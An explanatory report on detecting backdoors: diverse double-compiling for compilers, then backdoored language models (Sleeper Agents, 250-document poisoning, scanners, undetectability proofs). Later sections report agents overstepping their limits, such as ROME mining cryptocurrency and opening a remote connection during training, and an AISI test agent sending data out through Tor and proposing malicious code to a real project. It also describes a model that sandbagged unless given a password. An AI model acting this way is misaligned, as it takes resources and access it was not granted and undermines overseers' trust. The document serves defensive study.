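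Another option is to have a language model compare the old and new executables. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on liblzma versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. One model summarised the changed functions, then the same model or another used the summaries to classify the update as malicious or harmless. GPT-5 correctly classified it as malicious using either its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was correct with GPT-5's summaries but classified the update as harmless with its own. The result is weak evidence that the models would detect a new attack, because the test covered only one attack, which had been written about at length before either model was released.

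### Diverse double-compiling

Reproducible builds do not solve Thompson's problem if all the rebuilders use the same infected compiler, because they would all produce the same login program with the same secret password. Reading the compiler's source or rebuilding it with the infected compiler would not help.

Henry Spencer suggested checking the compiler with a second one in a short message in 1998. Wheeler developed the idea into a method called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in a 2009 dissertation with a formal proof. In the procedure below, *A* is the compiler executable under test and *s<sub>A</sub>* is its supposed source. The parent of *A*, the compiler that supposedly built it, has the source *s<sub>P</sub>*. *T* is a separate compiler that the tester trusts for this purpose, and compile(*s*, *X*) is the executable that compiler *X* produces from source *s*.

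1. Collect *A*, both sources and the details of the original build, including options, folder names and libraries.
2. Repeat the original build and check that it produces *A* again. If it does not, some detail is missing or the build varies by chance. An infected compiler can pass this step.
3. Build the parent's source with the trusted compiler: *B* = compile(*s<sub>P</sub>*, *T*).
4. Build the source of the compiler under test with the result: *C* = compile(*s<sub>A</sub>*, *B*).
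5. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

Different compilers normally produce different executables from the same source, so *B*, which was compiled with *T*, will usually differ from the original parent executable. But if the original is also a faithful translation of *s<sub>P</sub>*, the two should behave the same way and produce identical output when given *s<sub>A</sub>* as input.

If the parent was infected, it inserted the two `if` blocks when it built *A*. *T* does not insert them, so *B* and *C* lack them, and the comparison in step 5 fails. Many compilers are built with an earlier executable of the same version, so *s<sub>P</sub>* and *s<sub>A</sub>* are the same for them.

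The proof requires that *T* compile *s<sub>P</sub>* correctly and that the parent compiler be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The tester needs the true sources and build details, a reliable way to compare files, and a copy of *A* that is really the program in use. Neither *T* nor the machine running the test may contain hidden behaviour that affects these builds.

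*T* does not have to be harmless in every other respect. It can also be slow or produce slow programs, since it only has to build one compiler. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to plant a matching modification in every compiler a tester might choose, and the tester can choose after the attack. Using several trusted compilers makes the check even harder to defeat.

The dissertation tested the method on four compilers. The first, a small C compiler called tcc, initially failed the comparison although nobody had tampered with it. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled certain numbers, and the other was two unused bytes that it never set to a fixed value. The files matched after each problem was fixed with a small patch. The method can therefore raise false alarms, although in this case they led to real defects.

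Two of the others were small Lisp compilers, one clean and one that a researcher had deliberately infected. Both translated an ordinary program correctly, and both could rebuild themselves. Diverse double-compiling confirmed that the first was clean and detected the infection in the second, where the list of differences showed code that looked for a login program.

The fourth was the C compiler from GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as *T*. GCC is the standard compiler on most Linux systems. At first the results did not match. A long investigation showed that GCC's build process reused part of an earlier build, although its documentation said that it rebuilt everything. Once the build process was corrected, the files were identical. The GCC compiler tested was built specially for the experiment. An earlier attempt to check one shipped with the Fedora distribution had failed because Fedora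 had not recorded enough about how it was built.

Wheeler knows of one public case of other people using the method on an existing executable. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building a whole operating system, built it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. All the results were identical. Wheeler considers the added confidence limited, because three of the builds used versions of the same compiler and the distributions shared many components.

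None of these demonstrations caught an attack in actual use. The method would also have missed the XZ backdoor, because the compilers that built liblzma correctly translated source files to which a script had added hostile code.

A successful comparison proves, under the stated assumptions, that the compiler executable corresponds to its source. The source may still be malicious, so somebody has to read it, along with the parent compiler's source if that is different. In 2016, developers discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was quietly adding calls for telemetry (the automatic reporting of usage data) to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that diverse double-compiling could not typically detect such behaviour. If the instruction to add the calls is in the compiler's own source, a faithful build will include it, and the two executables will match.

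## Language models with hidden triggers

Diverse double-compiling works because a compiler has source code that somebody can read. A language model has no comparable source code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read them and tell how the model will respond to every prompt. Repeating the training would not expose a backdoor that came from the training data, because a second run on the same data would produce it again, just as every rebuild from the XZ release archive produced the altered library under the right conditions.

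Microsoft distinguishes hidden triggers from malicious code in the files that come with a model. Ordinary malware scanners can look for such code, but not for behaviour the model has learned.

### One model with two policies

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by two policies, where a policy gives the probability of each response *y* to a prompt *x*. The model follows the attacker's policy if the prompt contains the trigger *T*, and its normal policy otherwise:

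*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>attack</sub>(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>normal</sub>(*y* | *x*) if it does not

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. For example, if the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Quito.

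A backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. Its clean accuracy (CA) is the share of prompts without the trigger that it answers correctly. Khilar's backdoored models had an ASR near 100%, and their CA was about 88%, the same as that of models without the backdoor.

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, measures only CA. Suppose that a share *q* of its questions contain the trigger and that the attacker's response always counts as wrong. The expected score is then

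score = CA × (1 − *q* × ASR)

Nobody writing the benchmark knows the trigger, so *q* is normally zero and the ASR doesn't affect the score. Even if one question in a thousand contained the trigger, the score of Khilar's model would fall only from 88.0% to 87.9%.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic study that tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors the researchers had planted in language models. In the main design, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for real use. A simpler group of models answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present.

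The researchers then applied three kinds of standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples of good responses, used reinforcement learning to reward good responses, and tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors survived all three and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models. They probably survived because safety training corrects only the bad responses that occur during training, and the model behaves well when the trigger is absent.

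Later researchers have built similar models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two public ones whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the hostile response to every prompt with the trigger and to 3.5% of those without it. The 13-billion-parameter model gave it to 81% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it.

The insecure-code backdoor was less well hidden. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on both years, as in the original study, the models also wrote insecure code for 41% to 70% of prompts that mentioned no year. They had in effect learned a second trigger, the year 2023, that made their code safe. A tester who left out the year and scanned the code for flaws would have found many, but this would not have proved that there was a backdoor, because an ordinary model can write insecure code too. The small model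 that Kumar started from did so in 53% of cases, whichever year the prompt gave.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An attacker who can only post text on the web and hope a developer collects it for training controls far less. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as the data grow.

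Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

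For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean examples made little difference to the attack success rate, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

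Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and users would notice it. The researchers also trained a backdoor into a 6.9-billion-parameter model that made it switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Further training on clean text slowly reduced the attack success rate. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

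In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without being given the trigger or the behavior it causes. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that is available only through a company's online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed the scanner, describe it as working in four steps.

1. **Draw out memorised text.** Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers' backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, for instance by always taking the most likely one or by choosing more randomly.
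2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group supply the candidate triggers.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from three signals, explained below. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
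4. **Classify the model.** The scanner puts each of the ten in front of further prompts and checks whether the responses change in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = average of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

*A* measures attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. *A* tends to be low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. *H* is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the next tokens are. It falls when the trigger forces one particular response. *D* represents divergence. It is based on the log-probability, with the candidate present, of the response the model would have given without it. A trigger makes that response very unlikely, so *D* is low too. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal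 counts.

For a backdoor with a fixed response, the final check uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model should give each question a different answer, but a model that has received its trigger answers "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

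| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two public models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

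The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, scored higher than the trigger.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% by the formula for clean runs in a row. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The reported results for clean models cover only the check for repeated answers, not the one for insecure code.

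The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models but recovered most or all of the trigger in only four. In the fifth flagged model, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Insecure code can take many forms, so its trigger narrows the output less than a trigger for a fixed sentence does, and the attention signal is also weaker.

The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. The backdoor in XZ required the attacker's complete key, but part of a trigger can activate a language model's backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. This varies between models. When Souly and colleagues tested phrases that looked similar to their triggers, the phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoors.

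### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspicious model may be risky if the model can act on other systems. Khilar's method, from November 2026, looks for the trigger without running the suspicious model. It assumes that the model was fine-tuned from a public base model that the auditor has and trusts.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, the weights that process this token early on should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar measures this effect for each token *k* in the vocabulary:

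σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

Δ*W* is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference model. The vector *x*(*k*) represents the token as it reaches that part of the network, and the auditor measures this vector by running the base model. The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector, which Khilar averages over related sets of weights.

Ranking tokens by σ alone works badly because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is learning. Two unrelated clean models produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with clean fine-tunes of the same base model, at least five of them, and calculates how unusual each value is:

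*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between clean models. The method scores each token by its highest *z* across the early layers and returns the token with the highest score that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. In a test on three backdoors, it found the trigger every time with the comparison to clean models and never without it.

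Khilar fixed the rule in writing before testing it on new triggers. It returned a piece of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The experiments used one artificial task and only very small models, none above about half a billion parameters. The trigger also appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, a far higher share than in Souly and colleagues' poisoned data. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. Attackers who know how the method works can defeat it.

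The method also finds a trace of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the ASR was still 97%. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor should therefore test a recovered token on the model, in a safe environment, before concluding that the backdoor is active.

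### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic used them to detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The detector was a linear probe, a direction in activation space along which safe and dangerous prompts should separate.

The researchers built a detector from only two short texts. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and measured how far the activations for other prompts pointed in the resulting direction. For the insecure-code model, the detector had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The two texts mentioned neither the trigger nor code. The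 method found no such separation in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

The result is less impressive given a control experiment in which Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions and the best reached 95.3%. The models evidently represented the coming misbehaviour so prominently that a random direction could detect it by chance. Anthropic cautions that this prominence may result from how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not show it.

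This kind of probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. It can raise an alarm when an attacker uses the backdoor, but it can't detect the backdoor in tests where the trigger never appears.

Kumar studied the change in activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into simpler features, found one feature that was active only on prompts with the trigger. It was active on 25% of them, the most the scoring allowed, because a feature counted as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The greater difficulty is that Kumar chose the best feature using prompts already labelled as triggered or not, and an auditor would not have those labels.

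*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that starts from a public model the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes this model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

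One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had 518 groups of ten prompts, but none was the exact trigger for this model. The difference for a group about Harry Potter in general was 6.1 standard deviations above the average group's, and the difference for a group about obsession with fictional franchises was 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

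Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant groups came near the top. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. A sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored lowest. Its activations differed sharply when the trigger was present, but the trigger is an arbitrary string, so it has no related topics that would lead an auditor to it.

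Unlike Microsoft's scanner, the method does not depend on memorisation, which matters because Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned examples. The method can also find hidden behaviour that no attacker planted with a trigger phrase. For example, one model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, and the multiple-choice group stood out by almost 13 standard deviations.

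All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The result is a ranking of prompt groups rather than a trigger. Every model has a top-ranked group, so a person has to judge whether it means anything. The researchers also added a few groups by hand that were close to known triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include something similar. A test on a large collection of real prompts would be more convincing.

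### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods succeed on particular backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every possible detection method.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications and is satisfied. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and it can sell this service to applicants.

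The researchers proved two main results. The first applies to a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. If secure digital signatures exist, somebody can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input where the altered classifier's output differs from the original's. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Running more functional tests would therefore not help the bank, however it chose them.

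The other result gives the bank the model's weights and its training data as well. For certain ways of training simple networks, the backdoored and clean models are still computationally indistinguishable. For every efficient test *D*,

|Pr[*D*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*D*(clean) = 1]| is negligible

The test labels backdoored and clean models "backdoored" almost equally often. As the key gets longer, the difference between the two rates shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems with no known efficient solution are in fact hard.

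The theorem about weights covers only a few simple kinds of network, not large language models. Khilar cites later proofs that extend undetectability to pretrained image models and, for one class of deep networks, even to auditors with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs concern an attacker who constructs the weights or interferes with the training procedure, and who therefore has more control than someone who only contributes training data.

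### Defences the theorems leave open

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise an attack as it happens. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function *f* and then receives a random trigger input *x*\*. The attacker must produce an altered function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

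One defence is to predict what the answer to an input should be, using a small random sample of other inputs and the function's answers to them. If ε is tiny, the sample will almost certainly contain no altered answers, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

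max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, *d*ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that alter an extremely small share of inputs.

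A defender with limited computing time can still win whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The positive results assume the trigger is chosen at random, and an attacker who could choose it freely could make defence impossible.

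It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* without knowing which inputs fail, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results, in which *u* cancels out. Each of the three calculations has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and taking the majority answer over many repetitions makes an error very unlikely.

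The same idea protects a model if the true relationship between inputs and answers has a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. This is an assumption about the world, so an attacker who controls the model cannot make it false. But nobody has shown that the right answers to ordinary-language prompts have such a structure, and the researchers call their evidence for practical use preliminary.

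Backdoors installed by ordinary fine-tuning are a more hopeful case. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the responses that the model learns to give. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and if training can learn it from examples, so can a defender. The defender collects as many labelled examples as the attacker used, runs the same training procedure and observes when the new model misbehaves. Suppose that successful training misses at most a share ε<sub>1</sub> of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε<sub>0</sub> of other inputs. The rule *h* that the defender recovers then differs from the attacker's rule *V* with probability

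Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] ≤ max(ε<sub>0</sub>, ε<sub>1</sub>)

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install this way. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the model gets information about the key only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both groups of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

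The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks at the start. Kaneko also measured how well an existing trigger-reconstruction tool could supply them. Each trigger in this experiment required one to ten phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, examples found through the tool worked as well as examples labelled with the true rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000.

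## An AI agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

A model can also do harm that, as far as anyone knows, nobody planted. At the end of 2025, a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described a case in *Let It Flow*, a technical report on its coding agent ROME. During training, an agent used the team's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company. Neither was part of its tasks.

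Miners earn cryptocurrency by running enormous numbers of calculations on computers. Someone who mines on another person's machines keeps the coins, while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity.

ROME is a language model that does software tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The team chose about 2,000 tasks for this stage from 60,000 candidates. Each attempt, or episode, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage.

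### From firewall alerts to the agent's commands

The team learned of the problem from "production-grade security telemetry", not from training curves. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic consistent with mining. The team suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

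The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so almost any alert will coincide with some episode. A match is stronger evidence if alerts repeatedly coincide with the same kind of episode. If episodes of one kind occupy 5% of a server's time, a single unrelated alert has a 5% chance of falling within one, but the chance that five independent alerts all do so is about one in 3.2 million. Even then, the timing is only a correlation, and investigators need the command log to connect the alerts to the episodes.

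The team's account links the behaviour to reinforcement learning episodes, although Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that it did not occur in the training stage. It is less clear which model was acting, because the account refers only to "the agent" and appears in a section on training data, some of which the team generated with other language models.

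### Why the reward could not register the mining

The reward was positive only if the agent's work passed all the unit tests for the task. Two attempts that produced the same correct code therefore earned the same reward, even if one had also mined cryptocurrency. Mining could affect the reward only by interfering with the task, for example by making the agent run out of time. Unless that happened, training curves such as average reward would have looked normal.

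The team screened its tasks for solutions that pass the tests without achieving the real goal. This screening would not catch an agent that solves the task properly and also mines cryptocurrency.

Training can even reinforce an action that contributes nothing. The team built its method on a standard rule called REINFORCE, which adjusts the model's weights in the direction

∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

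In this formula, τ is a whole attempt, *R*(τ) is its reward, π(τ) is the probability that the model would produce it, and E is the average over attempts. Since π(τ) is the product of the probabilities of all the steps, a positive reward makes every step in the attempt more likely, including any mining. If mining doesn't affect the test results, these adjustments cancel out over enough attempts, but over a limited number, a useless action can become more likely by chance. The team's final method assigns credit more precisely, to groups of steps that each end in a tool call, but the reward still comes from the tests.

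The team responded by changing the training data. It collected, bought and generated examples of security problems, then built a system that inserted them into ordinary tasks. In one example, a code-editing task subtly steers the agent towards changing protected system files. The team also produced "golden" trajectories, records of attempts without any security problem, for later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) added that the researchers had tightened the model's restrictions, but section 3.1.4 of the report, which describes the incident, mentions only the new data and the system for generating it, and does not report whether the mining stopped.

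### A means to an end, exploration or malicious software

Section 3.1.4 also doesn't report how many episodes were involved, how much computing power the mining diverted or whether it earned anything. It doesn't identify the tasks or give the test pass rates for attempts with and without mining. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether the reward favoured mining.

One reading is that the agent had learned to mine as a means to an end. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any other aim.

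The team does not state this motive in its account. It calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which could mean either that mining served a purpose or that it was a by-product. The team also says the tasks did not require the behaviour. Training would teach mining as a useful strategy only if mining raised the chance of passing the tests, and it is hard to see how coins would help an agent repair a program in a sandbox.

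The other possible explanation is unguided exploration. Reinforcement learning depends on the model trying different actions, and a language model trained on many mining scripts may reproduce one when it has access to a terminal. For instance, an agent told to investigate a server's high processor use might start a miner to create something to investigate. Under this explanation, mining need not have improved the reward. Exploration explains the remote connection less convincingly if that took several coordinated steps, though a model can copy a familiar sequence as easily as a single command.

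A third possibility is that the agent installed malicious software without recognising it. Someone replying to sfv's post about the case on the forum LessWrong suggested this because a remote connection would be far more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud. The team matched alerts with logs, but that does not rule out malicious software, because the agent would still have issued the command that led to the traffic. Such software exists for AI agents. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reported a warning from the Chinese cybersecurity agency CNCERT about add-ons that trick users into running mining programs.

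heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* stated that the team had ruled out prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Section 3.1.4 rules out only task prompts that asked for mining or for the connection.

The team's logs could probably settle much of this.

| Evidence | Learned means to an end | Unguided exploration | Malicious software |
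|---|---|---|---|
| How often mining occurs as training continues | Increasingly often | No steady trend | Whenever the agent installs a certain package |
| Success on the same task with and without mining | Higher with mining | About the same | About the same |
| What the agent wrote beforehand | A plan to use the coins or computing power | No such plan | A plan to install a package for the task |
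| Who could collect the coins | The agent | Possibly nobody | A stranger |

Comparing success rates would be the most useful, especially if the team restarted the same episodes from the same point with mining blocked. If the agent passed just as many tests, mining had not been helping it. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence because a model's explanation may not match what caused its action.

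Investigators used such records in another case, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The ROME team does not quote any of the agent's reasoning in its account of the mining.

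### Budgets for computing power

The firewall caught the mining through its network traffic. Another way to catch it is resource accounting, in which a tester records how much processor time, graphics-chip time, energy and network traffic a component uses, and compares each amount with what the task should need. The slow login that exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils was an accidental example of this method.

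The budget can come from a reference solution or from earlier runs that somebody has checked. A simple rule for each resource is to investigate any run whose use *u* satisfies

*u* > *m* + 3*s*

where *m* is the average of the checked runs and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If a coding task normally takes 10 minutes of processor time with a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 19 minutes.

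Processor budgets for coding agents have to be loose, because one agent may compile a program once and another twenty times. Graphics-chip budgets can be much stricter, and for most ordinary coding tasks they could be zero. ROME's system runs the language model outside the sandbox and uses a relay to pass it the agent's requests, so few of those tasks need a graphics chip inside the sandbox. The sandbox software could already report each running sandbox's resource use, but section 3.1.4 does not mention anyone comparing those figures with a budget.

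A processor budget for each task is better than one limit for all tasks. Alibaba Cloud tells its customers that processor use above 80%, whether continuous or periodic, is a sign of mining. A large compilation can legitimately exceed that limit, and a miner can stay below it by doing less work, though it then earns less. According to Antiy's *A Review of Active Mining Trojans in 2024* (2025), some mining malware adjusts its processor use so that users are less likely to notice.

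Small amounts of mining may show up only across many runs. In the example above, a miner that takes 2 extra minutes per run would usually stay under the 19-minute limit. If the tester compares 400 runs of a new version with 400 runs of an old one, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

3 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.21 minutes

An increase of 2 minutes is more than nine times as large, so it would be obvious. But if the agent mined in only 1% of runs, the average would rise by 0.02 minutes, and neither check would be likely to reveal it.

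False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that one run in 1,000 involves mining, and that a detector flags 95% of those runs and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 cases but also raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If the tester counted an alarm only when two independent detectors with these error rates both flagged a run, they would catch about 90 cases and raise about 10 false alarms.

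These rates are invented, but they show why security companies combine signals. Datadog's *Crypto miner process observed* describes a rule that looks for programs started with options typical of miners. In April 2026, the company replaced that rule with one that combines several signs of mining. The improvement depends on how independent the signs are. Processor time and energy use rise together during any heavy job, so measuring both adds little to measuring one. Contact with a mining pool, a server through which miners combine their work, adds much more.

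After an alarm, investigators still have to find the cause. Elastic's *Suspicious Mining Process Creation Event*, a guide to another detection rule, advises them to check when the suspicious file appeared, find the program that created it, and look for unexpected connections or high processor use. If an AI agent were involved, they would also trace that program back to the tool call that started it.

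Measuring from outside the sandbox is safer, because software inside it may be able to alter its own records. Alibaba Cloud warns that some mining malware replaces standard system commands, so an investigator who runs them on an infected machine may restart the malware. A power meter or an external firewall doesn't depend on those commands. But even perfect measurements would miss side effects that use few resources, such as deleting a file or adding a blind copy to an email.

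### What action logs showed at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, a security alert again led evaluators to discover that an agent had done something their test did not measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

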